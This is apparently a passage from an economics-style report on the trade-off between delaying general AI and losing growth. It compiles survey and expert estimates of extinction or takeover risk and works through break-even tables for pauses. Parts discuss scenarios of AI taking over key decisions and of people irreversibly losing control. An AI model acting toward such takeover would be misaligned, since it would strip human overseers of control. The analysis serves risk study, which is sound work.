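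The Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel similar questions in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers for scenarios of slow and rapid progress by 2030, which are much like those in the institute's survey of growth forecasts. The rapid scenario is again close to general AI.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome and horizon | Assumes general AI? | Median |
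|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | No | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| 655 researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | No | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| 661 researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control advanced AI, at any time | No | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
| 2,704 researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | Yes | 5% (mean 9%) |
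| Researchers, 2019 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Yes | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | No | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | No | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | No, slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | Nearly, rapid progress | 10% |

### Individuals

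Growiec and Prettner list well-known people's estimates of the risk, taken from a page kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Yudkowsky puts it above 95%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety above 80%, and Kokotajlo at 70%. The three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks disagree widely, with Geoffrey Hinton at 50%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Yann LeCun below 0.01%. Among company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the risk at 10 to 25% and Elon Musk at 10 to 20%.

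Growiec and Prettner write that such figures typically refer to human extinction this century. But the people who gave the figures chose their own wording, and the table gives no dates or conditions. The paper also says that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction by 2100 at one in six, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. But Ord's estimate covered the century after 2020 and was for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

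More estimates followed in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, then put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) specifies that his estimate covers the next decade and lists two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

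Williams's condition is very useful here because it defines p as the risk without the delay. Hubinger's stated 10% may already allow for some chance that governments step in, in which case the risk without any policy would be higher. Other warnings have no number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

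### Matching the estimate to the calculation

The break-even figure of 0.67 points applies if general AI would otherwise arrive now and start raising growth. The risk estimate must be conditional on the same scenario, but most published estimates aren't. A forecaster who doubts that anyone will build general AI this century will give a low probability of catastrophe even if they think the technology would be very dangerous.

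Growiec and Prettner show how much this can matter. They split each estimate into the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives, the chance that it then takes over, and the chances that its goals conflict with ours from the start or come to conflict later. To reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38%, they use a 20% chance of arrival and 10% for each of the others. Dividing 0.38% by 20% gives a risk of 1.9% if such AI does arrive. The share of the risk that must be removed is then about 34%, whereas at 0.38% no policy could break even. Growiec and Prettner warn that they invented these components, so the 1.9% is not the superforecasters' own estimate. But anyone who starts from an unconditional estimate needs to divide it by their own probability that general AI arrives.

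The 2026 panel avoids this problem because its members assumed a level of progress before they estimated the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the same panel's forecasts of GDP growth under different levels of AI progress, so an analyst could take both the risk and growth estimates from one group.

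The panel's 10% has to be converted into an equivalent risk of extinction, because it includes disasters that most people survive. In the 2022 tournament, extinction made up roughly a fifth of the probability of an AI catastrophe on this scale (0.38% out of 2.13% for superforecasters, and 3% out of 12% for specialists). If the same holds for the newer panel, about two of its ten percentage points are extinction. The other eight are disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, so for people now alive they are equivalent to at least another 0.8 points of extinction. This brings the total to 2.8%, and a delay that reduced both dangers in proportion would have to remove about 23% of the risk. Treating the whole 10% as extinction would lower the required reduction to 6%.

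The risk estimate also depends on the forecast's horizon. Under rapid progress, the panel's median forecast is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The reference case counts only the next 40 years of people's lives, so it would exclude some of the deaths in the 2100 forecast.

AI Impacts' questions have a different ambiguity, since they combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Grace thinks literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind. Suppose it accounts for one percentage point of the 5% estimate. Someone who thinks disempowerment is as bad as extinction can use the full 5%, which gives a required share of 13%. Someone who thinks people now alive would be just as happy without control of their future should use 1%, which gives 66%.

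Very mild definitions of catastrophe produce large probabilities that hardly affect the calculation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A million people are about 0.012% of humanity, so for people now alive, a 10% chance of that many deaths is equivalent to about a thousandth of a percentage point of extinction risk.

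### How wording and audience change the answer

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the general category includes it. Yet when AI Impacts surveyed researchers, the median estimate was 10% among those asked about loss of control and 5% among those asked the general question. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been comparable. Perhaps naming a specific cause made extinction easier to imagine.

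Small changes in wording have also moved the same researchers' forecasts of progress. Grace and colleagues found that the researchers collectively estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the estimated date was 2116.

The largest known effect comes from an experiment with college graduates. Some first read the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers' answers were too high by a similar factor, no delay in the reference case could break even.

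AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt that. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had more chance to compare it with other rare events, also give slightly higher numbers than the rest. The experiment is a reason to distrust small probabilities from untrained people, but it doesn't show which of the two formats produces better answers.

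Answers to even a careful question can mislead if they are misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute once wrote that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later pick that scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute changed the wording after readers complained, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

A risk estimate can depend as much on who answers as on what they read. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question as the AI Impacts researchers and gave a mean of 50.5%, while the researchers' mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, though the Harvard question also added the word "unimpeded" and was asked more than two years later.

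Critics suspect a milder version of the same bias in the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. But the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is strong evidence that the median is not the result of worried researchers volunteering in large numbers.

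People who are more familiar with the arguments about AI risk seem to give higher estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that the least worried tended to know the least. This may be because learning the arguments makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

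### Mean or median

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. With a spread that wide, the choice of average has a large effect on the share of the risk that must be removed. That share is 13% using the median answer of 5%, and 3.5% using the mean of 16.2%.

Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the chance of catastrophe is then the average of their probabilities. The median would be 5% whether the most worried researchers said 20% or 90%. But the mean gives careless answers full weight, and a few at the top of the scale can raise it a lot. Anyone who uses the median for that reason should at least check whether the mean would change the decision.

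Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and most answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have published, so including their answers would count the same opinions twice.

### What is known about accuracy

Forecasts on the website Metaculus imply a risk of human extinction from AI of about three percentage points by 2100, but Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that this is probably too optimistic. Forecasters lose nothing by wrongly predicting survival, since no one would be alive to check the forecast or care about their scores.

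Shorter-term forecasts are the next best evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

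This doesn't make the specialists' 3% more reliable than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and accuracy on those questions didn't correlate significantly with beliefs about long-run risk. Both groups also overestimated progress on cheap green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they didn't consistently underestimate technological progress.

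AI researchers have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

These misses are a reason to raise the probability that general AI arrives soon, which also raises old unconditional estimates such as the 0.38%. They are much weaker evidence about how dangerous general AI would be once it existed.

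### Why neither a low nor a high estimate is enough

LeCun's risk estimate is about 1/67 of the break-even reduction, so by that estimate the delay would not be justified even if it removed all the risk. The same holds with immediate catch-up, because the break-even reduction would still be more than nine times the whole risk.

A policy can also fail at a higher risk estimate if it cannot remove part of the danger. Suppose that a delay, like the spending in Jones's central case, could remove at most half of a 1% risk. That reduction of 0.5 percentage points would be less than the 0.66 needed to justify the delay. With immediate catch-up, the delay would need to remove only 0.09 points and could easily be worthwhile.

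But the low estimate rules out a delay only for people who are confident that the high ones are wrong, and people who find the low estimates convincing are rarely that certain. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to a risk of 0.4% and 10% weight to a risk of 20%. Their overall risk estimate is about 2.4%, so a delay has to remove about 28% of that risk to break even.

At the other end, a 50% risk lowers the required share to less than 1%, but a delay might not achieve even that. Safety researchers could spend the ten years without learning how to control general AI, perhaps because they had no such system to study. Many people give very high estimates because they expect the problem to be extremely hard, which is also a reason to doubt that ten years would be enough to solve it.

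An analyst can include this doubt by multiplying the risk a successful delay would remove by its chance of success. If the risk is 10%, the break-even reduction is 0.60 percentage points. A delay that would halve the risk if it worked, and otherwise change nothing, is then worthwhile if it has at least a 12% chance of working. If failure would instead add one point of risk, for example through a sudden restart, that chance must be at least 27%.

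The closest thing to a published estimate of how much risk a delay might remove comes from the 2026 panel, whose experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Many explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. A ten-year delay would not remove the full eight-point difference, since general AI would still arrive afterwards. To break even, after the conversion to extinction described above, it would have to remove about 2.3 points, a little under a third of the difference.

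## Running the calculation across the published ranges

Suppose a ten-year delay would halve a 5% risk of catastrophe. With logarithmic utility, the delay is worthwhile for someone who expects general AI to add one percentage point to growth, but not for someone who expects it to add eight. With a utility curvature of 2, the delay is worthwhile for both.

The tables below combine four growth boosts with four levels of total risk. The other inputs come from the reference case, so the policy forgoes half the boost and the economy never catches up. Each cell gives the break-even risk reduction in percentage points, including the factor (1 − p). The share of total risk the policy must remove is in brackets. "Impossible" means the break-even reduction is larger than the total risk. The tables count only lost consumption, and all figures are original calculations.

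**Logarithmic utility**

| Growth boost | 0.4% total risk | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.07 (17%) | 0.06 (1.3%) | 0.05 (0.3%) | 0.03 (0.07%) |
| 1 point | 0.66 (impossible) | 0.63 (13%) | 0.53 (2.7%) | 0.33 (0.7%) |
| 8 points | 4.6 (impossible) | 4.3 (87%) | 3.7 (18%) | 2.3 (4.6%) |
| 28 points | 11 (impossible) | 11 (impossible) | 9.1 (45%) | 5.7 (11%) |

**Curvature of 2**

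| Growth boost | 0.4% total risk | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.04 (11%) | 0.04 (0.8%) | 0.04 (0.2%) | 0.02 (0.04%) |
| 1 point | 0.37 (93%) | 0.36 (7%) | 0.30 (1.5%) | 0.19 (0.4%) |
| 8 points | 1.1 (impossible) | 1.0 (21%) | 0.87 (4.4%) | 0.55 (1.1%) |
| 28 points | 0.85 (impossible) | 0.81 (16%) | 0.68 (3.4%) | 0.42 (0.8%) |

In the first table, the cell for a one-point boost and a 5% risk describes someone who expects general AI to raise growth from 2% to 3% and thinks there is a 5% chance that it kills everyone. For that person, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to below about 4.4%, a reduction of about an eighth. One row down, where growth would rise to 10%, the delay has to lower the risk to below about 0.7%. In the bottom row, it would have to lower the risk by 11 percentage points, which is impossible because the risk is only 5%.

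As the risk rises from 0.4% to 50% along a row, the break-even reduction falls by about half. The required share falls to about 1/250 of its starting value.

With logarithmic utility, a delay can break even only if the total risk is above about 0.07%, 0.7%, 4.4% or 10%, depending on the growth boost. With a curvature of 2, the cutoffs are about 0.04%, 0.4%, 1.1% and 0.8%. For someone who accepts a curvature of 2 and the superforecasters' median risk of 0.38%, the one-point boost is a very close case, because a delay would have to remove 98% of that risk to break even.

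The bottom two rows of each table make delay look better than it probably is, because they assume narrow AI would supply half of a very large boost. If it supplied none, two more cells in the first table would become impossible, those for an eight-point boost at 5% risk and a 28-point boost at 20% risk. At a curvature of 2, both would still be possible, with required shares of 51% and 13%.

### Changing one input at a time

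Each row of the next table changes one input from the reference case. The table omits the factor (1 − p), which would reduce every figure by the same proportion.

| Input | Values tried | Break-even, 1-point boost | Break-even, 8-point boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | 1, 5, 10, 20 years | 0.07, 0.36, 0.67, 1.1 | 0.5, 2.4, 4.6, 8.1 |
| Share forgone | 10%, 50%, 100% | 0.13, 0.67, 1.3 | 0.9, 4.6, 9.6 |
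| Catch-up | At once, none | 0.09, 0.67 | 0.6, 4.6 |
| Medical gains from general AI | None, ten more years of life, an end to nearly all deaths | 0.67, about 1.5, 4.6 | 4.6, about 5.5, 8.7 |
| Curvature | 2, 1 | 0.38, 0.67 | 1.1, 4.6 |
| Value of a life-year, in years of consumption | 9, 6, 3 | 0.46, 0.67, 1.2 | 3.3, 4.6, 7.5 |

The middle figure for medical gains comes from a Forecasting Research Institute panel, which expects rapid AI progress to bring a ten-year jump in life expectancy, a large gain but far short of ending most deaths. If narrow AI could provide half of that gain, the extra life missed by people who died during a ten-year delay would add just under one percentage point to the break-even reduction. The highest figure also assumes that narrow AI provides half of the gain.

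Dividing the highest answer in each input's range by the lowest shows which inputs matter most. Total risk has the largest effect, changing the required share by a factor of about 250 across the grid, although it only halves the break-even reduction. The growth boost is second, with a factor of about 170 under logarithmic utility, followed by the length of the delay (about 15), the share forgone (about 10), and catch-up (about 7).

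The ranking of the remaining inputs by their effect on the answer depends on the growth boost. With a one-point boost, medical gains change the answer by a factor of 7 and curvature changes it by a factor of less than 2. With an eight-point boost, medical gains change it by a factor of 2 and curvature by a factor of 4. With a 28-point boost, curvature changes it by a factor of 13. The value of a life-year changes the answer by a factor of 2 to 3 for the one-point and eight-point boosts.

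Risk and growth come first in this ranking partly because people have published extreme estimates of both. If we consider only risks between 5% and 20% and growth boosts between one and eight points, risk changes the required share by a factor of about 5, and growth changes the break-even reduction by a factor of about 7. The share forgone then matters more than either. Forecasters have put far more work into estimating growth and risk than into estimating the share forgone.

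The length of the delay is the only input a government chooses. A government that is unsure about the others can still lower the break-even reduction by choosing a shorter delay, though that may also remove less risk.

Changing one input at a time can also mislead, because the effects don't simply multiply. With an eight-point boost, immediate catch-up alone divides the break-even reduction by about 7, and a curvature of 2 alone divides it by about 4. Together they reduce it to 0.45 points, about a tenth of the reference figure, whereas multiplying the separate effects would give 0.15 points, about a thirtieth. The combined effect is smaller than the product because, with a curvature of 2, more of the loss occurs during the delay itself, when people are still relatively poor, and later catch-up can't make up for those years.

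### Where people's actual views fall

Few people have published a growth forecast, a risk estimate and a view of the value of life together, so placing anyone in the grid takes some guesswork. The four combinations below are common enough to work through. The figures assume logarithmic utility unless otherwise noted.

**Explosive growth and high risk.** *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at 70%. With a 28-point boost, a ten-year delay would break even if it removed 3.4 percentage points of risk, about 5% of the total. If the delay gave up the whole boost, it would have to remove 7.7 points, or 11%. People with these views give up the most growth by waiting, but they can still justify a delay that leaves most of the risk in place.

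Gan gives an example of how much a delay might achieve on such views, starting from the AI Futures Project's judgement that developing AI at full speed brings a 75% chance of people irreversibly losing control of it. In Gan's plan, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, with no milestone more than a year late. Because the lab's total computing power has grown, this path takes a smaller share of it, and the lab uses the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of losing control falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

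Gan does not convert those lost services into risk. But if losing control is as bad as extinction, a one-year delay that gave up an entire 28-point boost would break even if it cut risk by about 0.6 percentage points. A fall of 67 points is about a hundred times what is needed to justify the delay. That conclusion depends on how much protection safety research provides, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured.

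**Explosive growth and low risk.** With a 28-point boost and a 0.4% risk, no ten-year delay can break even at either curvature. This is the strongest case for going ahead, but it requires a lot of confidence in the technology. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth can explode only if AI takes over the most important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back the economy. If a takeover is certain, a 0.4% risk means only a one-in-250 chance that the AI's goals conflict with ours, either at the start or later. Growiec and Prettner's very-low-risk examples, which they constructed to match well-known risk estimates, all assume that a takeover is unlikely, so they don't lead to explosive growth.

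**Modest growth and low risk.** In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. If AI adds one percentage point to growth, a delay can't break even unless the economy catches up afterwards, and even with immediate catch-up it would have to remove 79% of the risk. With Acemoglu's 0.1 points and no catch-up, it would have to remove 57%. Lower expected growth therefore reduces the economic cost of delay, but delay still isn't worthwhile if the risk is low enough.

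Some people in this position doubt that anyone will build general AI in the next ten years. If they are right, a ten-year narrow-only policy would forgo almost none of the growth they expect and remove almost no risk.

Delay is easiest to justify when the boost to growth is modest and the risk is appreciable. With the economists' one-point boost and the AI researchers' median risk of 5%, a delay must remove 13% of the risk to break even. This threshold rises to 28% with the 2.3-point boost forecast by the AI specialists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed. If the boost is one point and the risk is 20%, as the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study estimated, a delay needs to remove only 2.7% of the risk.

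Medical gains weaken this case considerably. With a one-point boost and a 5% risk, counting ten more years of life raises the required share from 13% to about 28%. If general AI would end nearly all deaths, and narrow AI could prevent half of them, the required share is 87%. So a person who expects modest economic growth can still have a strong reason to go ahead if they expect AI to do much more for medicine than for the rest of the economy.

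A public figure's place in the grid can also depend on which of their statements is used. Growiec and Prettner list Hinton's estimate as 50%, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives it as 10 to 20%. For someone who expects a 28-point boost, no delay can be justified at 10%, while a delay has to remove 45% of the risk at 20% and 11% at 50%. Axios also quotes Amodei as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents the same 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If Amodei's figure includes outcomes milder than extinction, it is too high to use in the grid.

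### Why growth and risk belong together

Growth forecasts and risk estimates both depend on how capable AI becomes, so choosing the most convincing one of each separately can lead a reader to the wrong cell. Jones argues that the worlds in which AI raises living standards the most are also those in which it seems most likely to threaten humanity's existence. An AI that can run companies and laboratories without people would be very productive, but also much harder to stop than a chatbot if something went wrong.

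The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some evidence for this. Its experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The median expert attributes about 30% of all risk of catastrophes on this scale to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. The forecast of ten more years of life is also conditional on rapid progress, so growth, medical gains and danger increase together.

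The experts' overall risk estimate, which doesn't assume any scenario, is 2% by 2050. Combining it with a growth forecast for the rapid scenario would count the benefits of rapid progress but less than half of its risk. Combining the rapid scenario's risk with an overall growth forecast would make the opposite mistake and understate the benefits lost by delaying.

People can also reach similar risk estimates for different reasons, which lead to different growth forecasts. Growiec and Prettner's illustrative figures give total risks of 19% for Bengio, 20% for Amodei and 15% for Musk. Multiplying out the same figures gives the chance that AI takes over, growth explodes and humanity survives, which is 6% for Bengio, about 10% for Amodei and 65% for Musk. The growth boost that fits a risk estimate near 20% therefore depends on the reasons for that estimate.

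Growth and risk are not perfectly linked. AI could be dangerous well before companies learn to use it profitably, and regulations or shortages could hold back growth without making AI any safer. Both possibilities justify giving some weight to a world of modest growth and high risk, but that world needs its own probability.

### Two worlds and their average

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the slow world, general AI adds one percentage point to growth and the risk of catastrophe is 0.4%. In the fast world, it adds 28 percentage points and the risk is 20%. A government must decide whether to delay general AI for ten years without yet knowing which world it is in, and it expects the delay to remove the same share of the risk in both. How large must that share be to justify the delay?

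The quick method is to average the inputs, which gives a growth boost of 14.5 points and a risk of 10.2%. With logarithmic utility and the other reference assumptions, the break-even reduction is 6.6 points, so the delay has to remove 64% of the risk.

The correct method is to work out expected welfare in each world and average the results. In years of present consumption, allowing for the chance of extinction, the sums are:

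| | Slow world | Fast world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 262.9 | 384.0 | 323.5 |
| Delay that removes no risk | 261.2 | 344.8 | 303.0 |
| Delay that removes all risk | 262.3 | 431.0 | 346.6 |

A delay that removes no risk loses 20.5 years of consumption on average. Removing all the risk would add 43.6 years. The delay therefore breaks even if it removes 20.5 ÷ 43.6, or 47%, of the risk. A government that expected to remove half of it should delay, but the quick method would lead it to go ahead.

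The quick method goes wrong because it averages risk and wealth separately. Nearly all the risk is in the fast world, where people would be rich and survival would be worth more than average. People there are also less likely to live to enjoy the extra growth, so less is lost by delaying than the averages suggest.

The result depends heavily on which world has the higher risk. If the two risks were swapped, so that the slow world had the 20% risk and the fast world the 0.4% risk, the average inputs would be the same, but the delay would have to remove 93% of the risk to break even. The quick method's 64% would be correct only if growth and risk were unrelated.

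With a curvature of 2, the quick method gives 9% and the correct one gives 5%. Swapping the risks raises the correct answer only to 6%, so most of the error has another cause. At this curvature, a delay reduces welfare more with the average boost of 14.5 points, which the government doesn't expect, than with a boost of either one point or 28 points. This is an example of the reversal described earlier.

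The error can be larger when the fast world is less likely. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If the fast world has that probability and utility is logarithmic, averaging the inputs gives a required share of 90%, while the correct share is 54%.

Averaging the two worlds' separate answers doesn't work either. With logarithmic utility, the delay would have to remove 166% of the risk in the slow world and 45% in the fast one. The average, 106%, would wrongly rule out any delay.

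The slow world has little influence on the decision in this example. If its risk were zero instead of 0.4%, the correct answer for two equally likely worlds would rise by less than one percentage point. The government would benefit much more from finding out how dangerous the fast world is and whether a delay would help there.

Averaging also explains a gap between two results from Jones mentioned earlier. The best amount to spend on AI safety is 15.8% of GDP a year with central inputs, but it averages only 8.1% when the inputs are drawn at random, because the draws that call for heavy spending don't make up for the third that call for none. (The comparison is not exact, since the time until the danger arrives averages 12.5 years in the draws and is 10 in the central case.)

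The 8.1% average assumes that the government knows the inputs in each draw, so it isn't necessarily what a government should spend. A government that doesn't know them would have to choose the single level of spending that gives the highest average welfare across all the draws. Jones also drew each input independently, so the simulations do not include a link between the size of the danger and how hard it is to reduce. If the largest risks are also the hardest to remove, both averages could be too high.

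## Testing each added year of delay

A ten-year delay can be worthwhile overall even if its last few years are not, because rapid early gains in safety can outweigh the losses from later years that achieve very little. A government that can end the delay at any time should therefore ask each year whether the safety gained from another year would outweigh the losses from waiting.

### The yearly test

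Suppose general AI has already waited some years, and launching it today would carry a risk p. Let U_now be people's lifetime welfare if developers launch today and humanity survives, and U_next the same total if they launch a year later. The algebra for a whole delay then gives a rule for one more year:

**continue if next year's fall in risk is greater than (1 − p) × (U_now / U_next − 1)**

The right-hand side is the yearly break-even. In the reference case with an eight-point growth boost, it starts at about 0.5 percentage points before multiplying by (1 − p). In the example below, it stays at 0.5 points, while the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year.

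| Year of delay | Risk at start of year | Fall during the year | Fall minus 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00 points | +0.50 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.66 | +0.16 |
| 7 | 5.3% | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| 8 | 4.8% | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.39 | −0.11 |

The government should end the delay after seven years. A ten-year delay would still do more good than harm overall, because it removes 6.5 points of risk and does harm equivalent to 5 points. So would a 16-year delay. But the net gain falls from 1.7 points after seven years to 1.5 after ten, so the last three years do slightly more harm than good.

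The delay should end once the risk drops below 5%, because another year would then cut it by a tenth, which is less than 0.5 percentage points. A higher starting risk lengthens the delay but doesn't change that stopping point. Starting from 20%, the risk takes 14 years to fall below 5%.

In the full reference case, each added year of delay costs less than the one before, because people have fewer years left to live with the income gap. If incomes caught up at once after the delay, each added year would cost more. The next table applies the test to the same falling risk, using the reference case's changing costs and the factor (1 − p). The last column also includes deaths, assuming that general AI would prevent nearly all of them and narrow AI would prevent half.

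| Growth boost | Stop, counting consumption alone | Stop, counting deaths too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Not within 40 years | After about 9 years |
| 8 points | After 10 years | After 3 years |

For someone who expects modest growth, lost income provides almost no reason to end a delay that is still making AI safer, but the deaths that occur during the delay do provide one.

The test can give the wrong answer if it covers only the next year. Suppose a delay is justified only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.5 points per year. Researchers spend one year building a laboratory, which lowers the risk by 0.2 points, and use it the following year to lower the risk by another 1.5 points. The first year would fail the test, although the two years together lower the risk by 1.7 points, more than the 1 point needed to justify them. A government should continue the delay if some further period,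 whether one year or several, would lower the risk enough to justify its full length.

### A six-month pause and an open-ended one

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to Jones's model of how long to run a dangerous AI. The AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and the economy grows at 2% during the pause and after people switch the AI off. In the cases Houlden tries, the six-month pause described earlier raises welfare only if the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.9% rather than 0.95%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, while losses are around 0.4%.

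Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The published results include a five-year pause, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which lowers it to 0.27%. Pausing was better than not pausing only if safety progress was fairly fast and either curvature or the discount rate was low.

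Those results contain an error. In a correction dated 14 August 2025, Houlden explains that the code had found a local best answer instead of the best overall, and that new code finds a pause worthwhile in some settings. The original table is still in the post, but it isn't reliable evidence that pauses are rarely justified. A yearly test that looks only one year ahead can also settle on a local best answer.

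### How long to wait for safer superintelligence

Bostrom weighs safety progress against the deaths that occur during the delay, using the same lifespans as in his 97% calculation. The table shows the optimal delays he calculates without discounting.

| Yearly fall in remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
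| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short. The longest come when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because very fast improvement soon leaves little risk to remove, and with very slow improvement more people die waiting than the extra safety saves.

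Other assumptions change these numbers but not the pattern. With safety improving by 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. In Bostrom's version where each extra year of life is worth less than the last, the wait is 8.4 years and the risk at launch is about 21%.

The death rate matters much more. With 10% yearly progress, no discounting and Bostrom's simplified death rate of 2.5% a year, it is best under his formula to launch once the risk falls to about 19%. With the actual death rate of about 0.76%, that threshold drops to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about 11 years. (The true wait would be a little shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.) The finding that short waits are best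 therefore depends heavily on the simplified death rate.

In a footnote, Bostrom summarises an earlier model of the trade-off between safety progress and the chance that something else destroys humanity first. The planner in this model waits until another year would improve the odds of a safe launch by no more than the yearly background risk from those other causes. By this report's own calculations, if the AI risk falls by 10% a year, the planner launches when it reaches about 1% given a background risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9% given a background risk of 1% a year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival may therefore wait much longer than someone who counts the deaths of people now alive.

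### The first months with a finished system

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until researchers have general AI, they must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work.

Bostrom models this as a burst of progress that soon fades. In most of the scenarios, risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before general AI exists. Once general AI exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or 10% a year for five years after that. Of the risk that remains when general AI becomes available, about 30% is gone after the first four months and 48% after 16 months. If risk then falls by 5% a year, the total reaches only 60% after the five further years.

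In a scenario where general AI is five years away and progress until then is 5% a year, the best pause after it becomes available lengthens with today's risk, from about four months at a risk of 5% to nine months at 20%, 1.3 years at 50% and 2.2 years at 80%.

This seriously challenges a narrow-only policy, whose ten years of delay come before general AI exists. At 5% progress a year, those years remove about 40% of the risk, less than the first 16 months with a finished system would remove. In the reference case with an eight-point boost, a ten-year delay loses about 4.6 points, and a 16-month delay loses about 0.6. When Bostrom also lets the planner choose how quickly to reach general AI, the best plan is often to hurry and then pause. In the five-year scenario with a 50% risk, the planner reaches general AI at once and launches it 1.3 years later. Bostrom also warns that people who think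 an early pause was pointless may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

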